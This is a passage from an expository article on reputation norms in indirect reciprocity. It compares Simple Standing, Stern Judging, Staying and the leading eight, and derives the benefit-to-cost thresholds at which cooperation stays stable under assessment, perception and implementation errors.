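# Third-order and history-dependent reputation norms in indirect reciprocity

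## How reputations are assigned and what the order of a norm means

Through indirect reciprocity, helping a stranger can leave the helper better off even if the stranger never returns the help. The helper gains a good reputation, and other people later favour those with good reputations. Biologists, economists and mathematicians study this with models in which a community follows a social norm, which consists of a rule for judging people and a rule for treating them according to those judgements. Under the simplest norms, observers consider only what a person did and, at most, the reputation of the person they did it to. Under third-order norms, observers also consider the reputation the helper already had, and under history-dependent norms they consider earlier reputations or a record of past dealings. More information allows finer judgements, but *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies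 cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) points out that it may also leave a norm more exposed to noise and error. More complex norms therefore may not support cooperation better than simple ones.

*The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) traces the idea to the biologist Richard Alexander, who described societies whose members constantly assess one another. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund later put it into computer simulations, in which each act of help raised a public "image score" and each refusal lowered it.

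Suppose Bob could have helped Carol, a neighbour with a good reputation, but didn't. Later he needs a favour from Alice, who has heard what happened and refuses. Reputation norms differ on whether the neighbours should now think less of Alice. The neighbours' judgement affects how the next person to meet her will behave, and what they will then think of that person.

### The donation game and the two parts of a norm

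Theorists reduce each such encounter to a donation game. A donor either cooperates (C), paying a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, or defects (D) and does nothing. The benefit exceeds the cost, b > c > 0, and only the donor makes a choice. In a single encounter without consequences, the donor does best to defect. But if everyone defects, everyone earns nothing, whereas if everyone cooperates and is a donor as often as a recipient, each person earns b − c for every two encounters. In the standard model, the population is very large and a new donor and recipient are drawn at random each round, so two people almost never meet twice and the recipient cannot return the favour directly.

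Each person has a reputation, good (G) or bad (B). The assessment rule R gives the donor a new reputation after an encounter, while the recipient's usually stays the same. The action rule S determines what a donor does. Both rules can use the context, which is the pair of reputations with the donor's first, so (G,B) means a good donor facing a bad recipient. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) uses R(X,Y,A) for the probability that a donor with reputation X, who took action A toward a recipient with reputation Y, comes out good, and S(X,Y) for the donor's action. Under the most common action rule, called discriminating, donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, whatever their own reputation. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2012) mentions another rule, under which donors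 help whenever their own reputation is bad, to clear it as fast as possible.

Researchers in this field use the term "social norm" differently. Santos and colleagues use it for the assessment rule alone, whereas Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, use it for the assessment rule and the action rule together. The wider sense is better for studying stability, because one person can disobey an action rule but cannot change how everyone else assigns reputations.

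### One refusal, judged four ways

The order of a norm measures how much information an assessment uses. Alice's refusal can serve as an example if we assume that the neighbours already consider Bob bad because of Carol.

Under a first-order norm, the donor's new reputation depends only on the donor's action. In image scoring, the standard example, helping is good and refusing is bad, so Alice becomes bad because she refused.

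Under a second-order norm, observers also consider the recipient's reputation. They can then distinguish refusing Bob, who has a bad reputation, from refusing Carol, who had done nothing wrong, and let Alice keep her good reputation when she refuses Bob. Such a refusal is usually called justified defection. A stricter second-order norm, Shunning, assigns a bad reputation to any donor who deals with a bad recipient, whether the donor helps or refuses.

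With a third-order norm, the donor's new reputation also depends on her current one. Under the norm called Staying, for instance, a donor's reputation doesn't change when she meets a bad recipient. If Alice refuses to help Bob, who is bad, her reputation stays good if it was already good, and stays bad if it was bad.

A fourth-order norm adds an earlier reputation of either the donor or the recipient. Santos and colleagues describe a version that uses the recipient's previous reputation as well as the current one. Observers could then treat Alice's refusal as fair if Bob was already bad before the incident with Carol, and as harsh if he had been good until then. Murase and Hilbe (2024) note in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* that this hierarchy can be extended indefinitely.

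The number of possible assessment rules grows very fast with their order. An assessment rule gives a verdict for each combination of inputs. With the action alone there are two combinations, hence 2² = 4 first-order rules. Adding the recipient's reputation gives four combinations and 2⁴ = 16 rules, adding the donor's reputation gives eight and 2⁸ = 256, and adding the recipient's previous reputation gives sixteen and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. (Each class contains the smaller ones, so image scoring is among the 256.) An action rule of up to third order specifies C or D for each of the four contexts, which gives 2⁴ = 16 action rules. Pairing these with the 256 assessment rules yields 4,096 norms, as Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) also calculate in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*. Sigmund judges most of these norms nonsensical.

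Many of the 4,096 norms are also duplicates, because "good" and "bad" are only labels. A community that swapped them everywhere would behave exactly as before, so most norms have a counterpart that differs only in its labels. Sixty-four norms are unchanged by the swap, which leaves (4,096 + 64)/2 = 2,080 distinct norms, the number Murase and Hilbe (2024) use. The same correction reduces the number of second-order norms from 64 (16 assessment rules times four action rules that depend only on the recipient) to 36. Of the 2,080 norms, 136 amount to always defecting and another 136 to always cooperating, so these make no use of reputation.

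Glynatsi and colleagues write that the action rule of a second-order norm depends only on the donor's reputation. They must mean the recipient's reputation, because their derivation later assumes that under such a norm neither the action nor the assessment depends on the donor's.

### Agreement, mistakes and stability

Public assessment means that everyone agrees on each person's reputation. One observer per group can be enough for this. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026), a random member of each group watches and broadcasts the verdict to the rest. Under private assessment, each observer keeps their own opinion of everyone, and the state of the population is a table called the image matrix, with a row for each observer and a column for each person judged. Two people can then apply the same norm to the same act and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose Carol considers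 Bob bad and Dave considers him good. If Alice refuses to help Bob, Carol judges the refusal justified and Dave judges it unjustified, so they now disagree about Alice too. Most exact results concern public assessment, because partly overlapping opinions are much harder to analyze mathematically.

People also make mistakes, and Glynatsi and colleagues model three kinds. In an implementation error, which occurs at rate μₑ, a donor who intends to help fails to do so, for example because they lack resources. Donors who intend to defect never make this error, since defecting requires no action. In a perception error, observers mistake a defection for cooperation, which defectors have an incentive to encourage. In an assessment error, which occurs at rate μ, observers see the act correctly but assign the wrong label. A donor whose action merits a good reputation therefore receives one with probability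 1 − μ, while a donor whose action merits a bad reputation receives a good one with probability μ. Under public assessment, the whole population shares the mistake, so assessment errors don't cause disagreement.

In a model without mistakes, if everyone is good and helpful, nobody ever meets a bad recipient, so a person who would refuse to help bad recipients behaves exactly like one who helps everybody. Sigmund adds implementation errors to the model partly to distinguish the two.

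A norm is evolutionarily stable if rare individuals who follow a different rule earn strictly less than those who follow the norm. Under public assessment the different rule is always a different action rule, because a handful of dissenters has no influence on how the population assigns reputations. That leaves 15 rivals to the action rule in force. Glynatsi and colleagues reduce the check to one comparison per context. Let Δv be the value of a good reputation, meaning the total future payoff that a person gains by being good rather than bad now, and let R already include the effect of errors. Where the norm prescribes helping, stability requires

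[R(X,Y,C) − R(X,Y,D)] Δv > c,

and where it prescribes refusing, the left side must be smaller than c. The bracket is the amount by which helping, rather than refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good reputation. If the two sides are equal in some context, a donor there loses nothing by switching actions, and the norm is not stable. Sigmund adds a caution: a norm that is stable in this sense resists people who act differently, but people who judge differently might still displace it.

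### Why image scoring gives no reason to refuse anyone

Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so with assessment errors alone, helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ whoever the recipient is. A donor should therefore help everybody if (1 − 2μ)Δv exceeds c, and nobody if it is less than c. Only when the two are equal does a donor neither gain nor lose by helping the good and refusing the bad. The main objection to image scoring in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) is that this discriminating rule can be at best a weak equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who departed from the prescribed action would be worse off.

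In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), the discriminating rule is stable under image scoring whenever γq > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a co-player's reputation and γ is the weight that agents place on the future. This is consistent with the point above because the agents in that simulation always defect against bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones. They cannot help a bad recipient for the sake of their own image, which is the deviation that otherwise makes the rule unstable.

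In this example, everyone starts out good and follows the discriminating rule. Bob means to help Carol but fails because of an implementation error, and he becomes bad. Alice then refuses to help Bob and becomes bad, as do Dave for refusing Alice and Eve for refusing Dave. One error has given four people bad reputations, though three of them did just what the action rule required. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, call a bad image contagious for this reason. Each of the four can recover by helping a good person at the next opportunity, but until then others will refuse them.

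If a share h of the population is good, a discriminating donor earns a good reputation only if they meet a good recipient and do not fail to help by mistake, which happens with probability (1 − μₑ)h. This is less than h, so the good share keeps shrinking, and in Sigmund's calculation it falls to zero. Alice would have done better to help Bob whenever a good reputation is worth more than c. In Sigmund's analysis, a mixture of conditional and unconditional helpers can sustain cooperation for a while, until random shocks lead the whole population to defect.

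### Simple Standing and Stern Judging

The economist Robert Sugden described a remedy in 1986, more than a decade before the simulations of image scoring. In his model, as *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* summarises it, everybody begins in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone else in good standing. Refusing to help a person who lacks good standing does not damage one's own. Two second-order norms, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, now use this idea. Under both, as under image scoring, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. The verdicts on helping and refusing bad recipients can be set in four ways, which give the four norms that *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* compares.

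| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, Bob's slip still makes him bad. But Alice stays good when she refuses to help him, so Dave helps her. Only Bob loses his good reputation, and he regains it by helping the next good recipient. With implementation errors alone, the share of people who are good, h, settles where h = (1 − μₑ)h + (1 − h), which gives h = 1/(1 + μₑ). If one attempt in a hundred fails, about 99 per cent of people are good at any time.

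Under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a donor does strictly better by refusing a bad recipient, and by helping a good one as long as (1 − 2μ)Δv exceeds c. A donor who helps a bad recipient under Simple Standing loses c and gains nothing, since either action earns a good reputation. Under Stern Judging, the donor also gets a bad reputation. This heavier penalty shows up in a calculation by Glynatsi and colleagues, who set b = 1 and all three error rates at 0.1 and compared followers of each norm with all 15 possible deviants. At both values of c they tried, 0.2 and 0.6, the average deviant fell further behind under Stern Judging.

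Simple Standing and Stern Judging are the only two second-order norms among the leading eight, the norms of up to third order that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa showed can keep full cooperation stable. They are a natural baseline for norms that also consider the donor's own reputation, because the added complexity is justified only if it achieves something these two do not.

Neither norm considers the donor's own reputation, so a bad person who refuses another bad person becomes good, which Sigmund finds odd. Sasaki and colleagues point out that when defectors make up most of a population, they come to look good by refusing one another and then collect help from the few discriminators. Under all four norms in the table, discriminators can take over from defectors only if they already make up at least c/b of the population, which is half when b = 2c. Justified defection protects cooperation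 once it is common, but it does not make cooperation easier to start.

### What economists mean by order

Economists who study the same problem use "first-order" and "second-order" differently, to describe whose past actions enter a person's record. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) defines a first-order record as one whose updates depend only on the holder's own action and current record. Updates to a second-order record can also depend on what the partner did to the holder in the same encounter. If the partner's record matters too, the record is interdependent. The paper gives eBay as an example of a first-order system, because users have no information about how a seller's past partners behaved. Its example of second-order information is Airbnb, where users can look up the feedback that a prospective partner left about earlier partners.

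The difference arises partly because these economists study games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose an action, so a record can include the partner's action. In a donation game, only the donor chooses an action. "Own-action record" and "outcome record" are clearer names for what the economists call first-order and second-order records.

| What an update can depend on | Term for the norm in biology | Term for the record in economics |
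|---|---|---|
| Own action | first-order (image scoring) | first-order (own-action record) |
| Own action and own current reputation or record | third-order, with the recipient ignored | first-order (own-action record) |
| Own action, own current record and the partner's action | no standard term | second-order (outcome record) |
| Own action and the partner's reputation | second-order (Simple Standing, Stern Judging) | interdependent |
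| Own action and both reputations | third-order | interdependent |

Some of the mismatch reflects a dispute about how much people can know. Clark and colleagues (2019) object that working out a person's standing requires knowing how their partners behaved, how the partners' partners behaved, and so on without end. In a model such as *Stern-Judging*, a donor instead looks up the recipient's current label, which already sums up the relevant past. This works only if some channel spreads the labels through the whole population, such as language or, in online trade, a central database. The economists' objection still applies to communities without such a channel.

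## How judging the donor's own reputation changes the incentive to cooperate

Simple Standing and Stern Judging ignore the donor's own reputation, so under both norms a reputation lasts only until the donor is next judged. A third-order norm can judge good and bad donors differently for the same act, so a reputation can still have some effect after that judgment. A good reputation that lasts longer is worth more, and people will give up more to keep it. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate this exactly for public assessment at any error rate. They work out how many people are good, then what being good is worth, and finally whether that outweighs what a donor gives up by helping.

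### How many people are good

Suppose everyone follows the same norm and a share h of the population is good. Let R_S(X,Y) be the probability that a donor with reputation X, who meets a recipient with reputation Y and follows the action rule, comes out good once errors have had their effect. Among people who have just acted as donors, the good share is then

h²R_S(G,G) + h(1 − h)[R_S(G,B) + R_S(B,G)] + (1 − h)²R_S(B,B).

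If this exceeds h, the good share grows, and if it is below h, the share shrinks. The share settles at h*, where the two are equal. Setting them equal gives a quadratic equation, which has exactly one solution between 0 and 1 as long as assessment errors occur. The population reaches h* from any starting point, because errors give some people good reputations even when everyone is bad, and some people bad reputations even when everyone is good.

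Stern Judging is the easy case because a donor who follows its action rule deserves a good reputation in all four contexts. With assessment errors alone, h* and every R_S therefore equal 1 − μ.

### What a good reputation is worth

If two people both follow the norm but one is currently good and the other bad, the good one can expect higher payoffs until later judgments erase the difference. Δv is the total payoff gap that builds up until then. Earlier models often calculated the value of each reputation separately, which requires a discount factor to keep the sums finite. Glynatsi and colleagues don't need one because the gap between the two values is finite without discounting.

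In each round a person is the donor or the recipient, with equal probability. Three quantities describe how the good person's round differs from the bad person's:

- u is how much likelier the good person is to receive help when they are the recipient.
- w is how much likelier the good person is to have to give help when they are the donor.
- ρ is how much likelier the good person is to come out of a turn as donor with a good reputation.

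A recipient's reputation doesn't change, so after a turn as recipient the whole gap Δv is still there. After a turn as donor, only the fraction ρ of it is left. Hence

Δv = ½(bu + Δv) + ½(−cw + ρΔv),

and solving for Δv gives

Δv = (bu − cw)/(1 − ρ).

In the numerator, bu is the extra help that a good person receives and cw is the extra help that they have to give. The denominator measures how long a reputation lasts. Written out, with the partner good in a share h* of encounters,

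ρ = h*[R_S(G,G) − R_S(B,G)] + (1 − h*)[R_S(G,B) − R_S(B,B)].

If good and bad donors have the same chance of a good verdict, both brackets are zero and a reputation lasts only until the next turn as donor. If bad donors are less likely to get a good verdict, ρ is positive, the denominator falls below one and Δv rises. Glynatsi and colleagues call such a norm "sticky". Under such a norm, the good person's advantage lasts for an average of 1/(1 − ρ) turns as donor.

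Second-order norms have no stickiness, and ρ and w are both zero. Under the discriminating action rule, only good recipients receive help, so u = 1, which leaves Δv = b. Intuitively, someone who is equally likely to be donor or recipient has an average of one turn as recipient before their next turn as donor. A good person receives b in that turn and a bad person receives nothing. When they next act as donor, they are judged again, and their old reputation no longer matters.

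### When an act of help pays for itself

Consider a donor with reputation X who faces a recipient with reputation Y. Measured against ending up bad, helping is worth −c + R(X,Y,C)Δv, because the donor pays c now and comes out good with probability R(X,Y,C). Refusing is worth R(X,Y,D)Δv. Helping is therefore better exactly when

[R(X,Y,C) − R(X,Y,D)] Δv > c.

Applied to all four contexts, this is the familiar test for evolutionary stability, which Glynatsi and colleagues state as Theorem 1. They checked the theorem by computing the payoffs of all 15 rival action rules directly, and found the same boundaries for the stable region.

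Under the inequality, a norm can strengthen the incentive to help by making the donor's new reputation depend more on the act, or by making a good reputation worth more. Simple Standing and Stern Judging already maximize the first factor. When the recipient is good, they judge donors who help as good and donors who refuse as bad, and only errors reduce the difference in their chances of being judged good, to 1 − 2μ. Taking the donor's current reputation into account can increase the second factor.

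Stability in this sense doesn't imply much cooperation. If nobody ever helps, reputations have no effect on how people treat each other, so Δv = 0 and refusing is always best. Under Shunning, as under Stern Judging, helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ. The donor's action toward a bad recipient makes no difference, so the discriminating rule passes the test at exactly the same b/c. But Shunning gives a bad reputation to every donor who meets a bad recipient. With assessment errors alone, h* is one half however rare the errors are, and donors help only half the time. This is possible because the test constrains the differences between verdicts, not how often donors are judged good overall, which determines the amount of cooperation.

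A similar test applies to agents that learn by trial and error. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* defines a pattern of behaviour as stable under reinforcement learning if each prescribed action has a strictly higher expected return than any alternative, with future rewards discounted by a factor γ. When agents almost always know their co-player's reputation, all of the leading eight are stable if γb > c. In simulations, agents that began by always defecting could learn each of the eight.

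### Stern Judging and Staying when one verdict in ten is wrong

A numerical example shows what a third-order norm can gain. Let assessment errors occur at rate μ = 0.1, with no other errors.

Under Stern Judging, h* = 0.9 and Δv = b. Helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good reputation from 0.1 to 0.9, so the donor gains by helping if 0.8b > c, or equivalently b/c > 1.25.

Under Staying (L7), a donor's reputation should stay as it is when the recipient is bad. Among people who follow the norm, this changes only one context. A bad donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes good under Stern Judging, unless observers make a mistake. Under Staying the same donor remains bad, and becomes good only through a mistake. R_S(B,B) therefore drops from 0.9 to 0.1, while the other three values remain at 0.9. The good share has to satisfy

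h = 0.9 − 0.8(1 − h)², or 0.8h² − 0.6h − 0.1 = 0,

which gives h* = (0.6 + √0.68)/1.6 ≈ 0.890.

A donor's current reputation now slightly affects its next one. After meeting a good recipient, good and bad donors are equally likely to have a good reputation next, but after meeting a bad recipient, the probability is 0.9 for a good donor and 0.1 for a bad one. Bad recipients make up 11 per cent of the population, so the average difference is ρ = 0.110 × 0.8 ≈ 0.088, and a good reputation is worth Δv = b/(1 − 0.088) ≈ 1.096b more than a bad one. Helping a good recipient still raises the chance of a good reputation by 0.8, so it is worthwhile if 0.8 × 1.096b > c, that is, if b/c exceeds about 1.14.

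| With μ = 0.1 | Stern Judging (L6) | Staying (L7) |
|---|---|---|
| Good share, h* | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Persistence, ρ | 0 | 0.088 |
| Value of a good reputation, Δv | b | 1.096b |
| Minimum b/c | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Donors help only recipients with good reputations, so the share of people with good reputations equals the rate of cooperation. Staying leads to about one in a hundred fewer acts of help than Stern Judging, because people with bad reputations take longer to regain good ones. But Staying sustains cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is between 1.14 and 1.25, and Stern Judging does not.

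Under Stern Judging, someone who never helps deserves a good reputation whenever they refuse a bad recipient, and occasionally gets one by mistake, so they are good 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. Under Staying, the figure is only 11 per cent, because refusing a bad recipient doesn't restore a good reputation. If c = 1 and b = 1.2, then over one turn as donor and one as recipient, the defector earns 0.18 × 1.2 ≈ 0.22 under Stern Judging, more than the 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 earned by a follower of the norm. Under Staying, the defector earns 0.13, less than the follower, who still earns 0.18.

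Not every way of making bad reputations last achieves this. Suppose errors are very rare and a norm forgives a bad donor who helps a good recipient only with probability p. The formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues then give a good reputation a value of Δv = b/p. If p is one half, this value is 2b, and a good donor would protect it even if helping cost nearly that much. But a bad donor who helps recovers only with probability p, so the expected gain is p × b/p = b for any p. Bad donors therefore help only if b > c, as they would with immediate forgiveness. Staying avoids this problem because it delays recovery only when both people are bad. Donors aren't supposed to help in those encounters, so the delay doesn't weaken any incentive to help.

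The advantage of Staying depends on errors. As errors become rare, h* approaches one, bad recipients almost disappear and Δv falls back to b. In that limit, all of the leading eight have the same threshold, b > c. In 2023, Murase and Hilbe studied the same limit for a wider class of norms, including ones with probabilistic verdicts, and found a related trade-off in which norms that correct errors quickly are stable only if the benefit is larger.

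### Staying as a refusal to judge

Sasaki and colleagues proposed Staying for a different reason. They considered the leading eight cognitively demanding, and noted that many participants in experiments seemed to judge people by their actions alone. They also thought observers dislike judging someone who has dealt with a bad person, since they may regret either verdict. Under Staying, observers judge as in image scoring when the recipient is good and abstain when the recipient is bad. Earlier computer simulations had used a similar rule called "us-TFT", but Sasaki and colleagues gave it a full mathematical analysis.

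Although Staying is a third-order norm, observers have fewer acts to judge under it than under Stern Judging. Sasaki and colleagues add that this makes a system of assessment less demanding to run, and so gives people less opportunity to rely on others' judgements without contributing any.

Theorem 1 concerns a population that already follows the norm. Sasaki and colleagues instead asked how many people have to follow it before it can spread. Their populations contain people who help everybody, people who help nobody and discriminators, and whichever type earns more than average becomes more common. Under Staying, as under Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning, such a population ends up consisting entirely of defectors or entirely of discriminators. When only these two types are present, Sasaki and colleagues calculate that discriminators win if their initial share exceeds

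μc/[λ(b − c)] under Staying, and c/(λb) under the other norms,

where λ = (1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ) is the difference that an intention to help makes to the verdict. With b = 1.5c and both error rates at 0.01, the threshold is about 2 per cent under Staying and 69 per cent under the others. (The caption to their figure gives 66 per cent for the others, which doesn't match the formula.) They also show that no second-order norm can bring the threshold below c/b, so the donor's own reputation achieves something here that the recipient's reputation cannot.

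The difference is large because discriminators and defectors both refuse bad recipients, and the two kinds of norm treat these refusals differently. Under a second-order norm, each refusal gives both types the same new reputation, whatever reputation they had before. Their reputations can differ only through encounters with good recipients, where discriminators also incur the cost c. When good recipients are rare, discriminators incur this cost less often, but their reputational advantage shrinks in the same proportion, so they do not spread. Under Staying, an encounter with a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. Discriminators who have earned a good reputation therefore keep it even among defectors, while nearly all defectors remain bad. The few discriminators then help one another and hardly anyone else.

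Sasaki and colleagues point out that L7, one of the leading eight, can produce the same reputations. They call this norm Strict-standing, while Glynatsi and colleagues call it Staying. The two versions are identical only if observers make no mistakes when they leave a reputation unchanged. Sasaki and colleagues' model rules out such mistakes because observers make no judgment in that case. In Glynatsi and colleagues' model, observers reassign the old reputation and pick the wrong label at rate μ.

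If observers in the example above abstain rather than judge again, the good share stays at 0.9 when μ = 0.1, Δv rises to b/0.9 ≈ 1.11b, and the minimum b/c is 1.125. So the small loss of cooperation under L7 comes from observers risking an error by judging again when the reputation was not supposed to change. Abstaining also slightly strengthens the incentive to cooperate.

Mistaken reassignments matter more for discriminators' ability to spread. In a population of defectors, nearly all recipients are bad, so these errors accumulate and few encounters correct them. When the errors are added to the equations of Sasaki and colleagues, with b = 1.5c and error rates of 0.01 as before, discriminators need an initial share of about 12 per cent rather than 2 per cent. This is still far below 69 per cent, but the near-zero threshold depends on observers being able to leave a reputation unchanged.

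### How the leading eight compare when errors are common

The leading eight norms all judge people who meet good recipients the same way, and differ only when the recipient is bad. Encounters with bad recipients hardly affect stability when errors are rare, but they do when errors are common. Glynatsi and colleagues derive Δv for each of the eight under assessment, perception and implementation errors. Setting the error rates to 0.1 in their formulas gives the following minimum values of b/c.

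| Norm | Assessment errors only | All three kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| L2 | 1.28 | 1.66 |
| Simple Standing (L3) | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| L4 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| L5 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Stern Judging (L6) | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| Staying (L7) | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| L8 | 1.14 | 1.32 |

For Simple Standing and Stern Judging the threshold has a simple form,

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)],

where ε is the rate at which observers mistake a refusal for help. Each kind of error makes the verdict depend less on what the donor meant to do, and the required benefit rises accordingly. The two norms have identical thresholds at every combination of error rates.

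Staying has the widest stable region of the eight. In the game that Glynatsi and colleagues use for their figures (b = 1, c = 0.8), if assessment errors are the only errors, Staying is stable up to an error rate of almost 15 per cent, while Simple Standing and Stern Judging are stable only below 10 per cent.

L8 does as well as Staying when only assessment errors occur, because it also keeps a bad donor bad after they refuse to help a bad recipient. It does slightly worse once observers can mistake refusals for help. Under L8, a good donor who helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation, so a good donor who correctly refuses may lose their good reputation if the refusal is mistaken for help. This can't happen under Staying, because observers disregard how a donor treats a bad recipient.

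L1 and L2 need the largest benefit for a different reason. Under these norms bad donors help everyone, including other bad people, which makes a bad reputation less of a handicap. With assessment errors alone, Δv is only 0.9b + 0.1c. Help from bad donors also raises cooperation slightly, to 91 per cent of encounters, compared with 90 per cent under L3 to L6 and 89 per cent under L7 and L8. In this example, norms that produce more cooperation need a larger benefit.

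These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the success of Stern Judging in evolutionary simulations. Its stable region is no larger than Simple Standing's and smaller than Staying's. Yet in *Stern-Judging*, for example, it was the norm that emerged from a model with selection at several levels. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that Stern Judging may succeed because it penalizes deviants more heavily.

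Stern Judging adds a penalty for people who help bad recipients. Suppose the benefit of being helped is b = 1, the cost of helping is c = 0.2, and 10 per cent of assessments are wrong. Someone who never helps is good 18 per cent of the time under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and so earns the same under both. Someone who helps everybody loses only 0.02 under Simple Standing, the cost of helping the one recipient in ten who is bad. Under Stern Judging, most of those acts also make the helper bad, so they are good 82 per cent of the time instead of 90, and the loss rises to 0.10. In a finite population, where a slightly worse strategy can spread by chance, a loss five times as large should make it harder for unconditional helpers to spread. The threshold doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on whether deviants lose, not on how much.

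Punishing indiscriminate helpers becomes essential outside the donation game. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested norms in games where both players act at the same time. When errors are rare, all of the leading eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma they consider, but only L2 and L6 do well across the other games. Staying fails in stag hunts, games in which each player does best to match the other's action. When a good player meets a bad one, the bad player cooperates because their partner is good, and the good player has to defect because their partner is bad. Defecting against a cooperator earns more in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt the good player would have earned more by cooperating, and under Staying this would not have harmed their reputation. Players who always cooperate therefore earn more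 than those who follow the norm, and can displace them. Under Stern Judging, cooperating with a bad partner brings a bad reputation, which removes the incentive to deviate from the norm.

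## Which third-order norms sustain full cooperation

Stern Judging and Staying are two of the eight norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found by checking every deterministic norm of up to third order. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), they paired each of the 256 assessment rules with each of the 16 action rules. They assumed a very large population, public reputations and occasional errors. For each pair, they asked how much people would cooperate and whether any of the other 15 action rules would earn more. In *The leading eight* (2006), they analysed what the successful pairs had in common.

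To be included, a norm must bring the cooperation rate close to one as errors become rare and be evolutionarily stable when errors are rare but still occur.

All eight norms treat encounters with good recipients in the same way. Whatever their own reputation, donors should help, and they come out good if they do and bad if they refuse. The norms also agree that a good donor should refuse a bad recipient and stays good by doing so. The table shows the remaining verdicts, on which the norms differ, and what a bad donor should do when the recipient is also bad.

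| Norm | A good donor who helps a bad recipient comes out | Two bad people meet: the donor should | A bad donor who helps a bad recipient comes out | A bad donor who refuses a bad recipient comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | good | help | good | bad |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | bad | help | good | bad |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | good | refuse | good | good |
| L4 | good | refuse | bad | good |
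| L5 | bad | refuse | good | good |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | bad | refuse | bad | good |
| L7 (Staying) | good | refuse | bad | bad |
| L8 (Judging) | bad | refuse | bad | bad |

### Why there are exactly eight

Murase and Hilbe (2023) derived the list mathematically in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*. Glynatsi and colleagues later derived it again from Δv, the value of a good reputation. Both derivations assume errors are so rare that two hardly ever occur together.

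Full cooperation can be sustained only if nearly everyone has the same label. If good people and bad people both made up a lasting share of the population, all four contexts would keep occurring, and full cooperation would require donors to help in every one. Donors would then help regardless of reputation, and people who never help would do best. Since the two labels are interchangeable, we can call the shared label good.

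**(G,G).** Almost every encounter is now between two good people. The donor must help, and helping must leave the donor good. Refusing must make the donor bad, because otherwise the donor could save c and keep a good reputation.

When a good donor meets a bad recipient (G,B), the donor must refuse to help. Nearly every donor a bad person meets is good, so if good donors helped bad recipients, a bad reputation would barely reduce the help a person receives.

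The verdict on this refusal depends on how bad reputations spread. Suppose Bob is the only bad person in the population. When he is the recipient, a good donor refuses him and becomes bad with probability 1 − R(G,B,D). When he is the donor, he follows the action rule and comes out good with probability R_S(B,G). He is equally likely to be in either role, so bad reputations die out only if

R_S(B,G) > 1 − R(G,B,D).

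With deterministic verdicts, each side is either 0 or 1, so the left side must be 1 and the right side 0. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient must therefore stay good, and a bad donor who meets a good recipient and does what the norm prescribes must become good. Image scoring and Shunning fail this test because the donors who refuse Bob become bad, so on average he creates one new bad person for every time he recovers.

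When a bad donor meets a good recipient (B,G), the norm can prescribe either helping or refusing. Under the leading eight, bad donors help. Helping must then make them good and refusing must leave them bad, or they would save the cost of helping by refusing.

This determines five of the eight verdicts. A sixth, on a good donor who helps a bad recipient, can be either good or bad. A good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays good and gives up nothing, so the donor refuses regardless of how others would judge helping.

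**(B,B).** Two bad people meet so rarely that the verdicts on helping and refusing don't affect the level of cooperation or the value of a good reputation. The donor should help if helping restores a good reputation and refusing doesn't, and should refuse under the other three combinations of verdicts. The one free verdict in (G,B) and the two in (B,B) therefore give 2 × 4 = 8 assessment rules, each with a single stable action rule.

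All eight norms are stable whenever b > c, because when errors are rare, a good reputation is worth b under each of them, and a good donor who refuses to help a good recipient saves c but loses that reputation.

Murase and Hilbe summarise the fixed verdicts and actions in four principles: maintenance of cooperation, identification of defectors, justified punishment, and apology and forgiveness. Under the last principle, bad donors apologise by helping a good recipient, which restores their good reputation.

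### What the third order adds to the list

Under a second-order norm, the donor's own reputation makes no difference, so the action and verdicts in (G,G) must match those in (B,G), and those in (G,B) must match those in (B,B). The first pair matches in all eight norms. For the second pair to match, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient must become good, which excludes L1, L2, L7 and L8. Helping a bad recipient must also lead to the same reputation for good and bad donors. This excludes L4, where a good donor who helps stays good but a bad donor stays bad, and L5, where the good donor becomes bad and the bad donor becomes good. Only Simple Standing (L3) and Stern Judging (L6) remain, as Murase and Hilbe also found by enumeration.

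The third order therefore adds six norms. When errors are rare, none of them can sustain cooperation at a smaller benefit than Simple Standing and Stern Judging need, and none produces noticeably more cooperation than those two.

### The secondary sixteen

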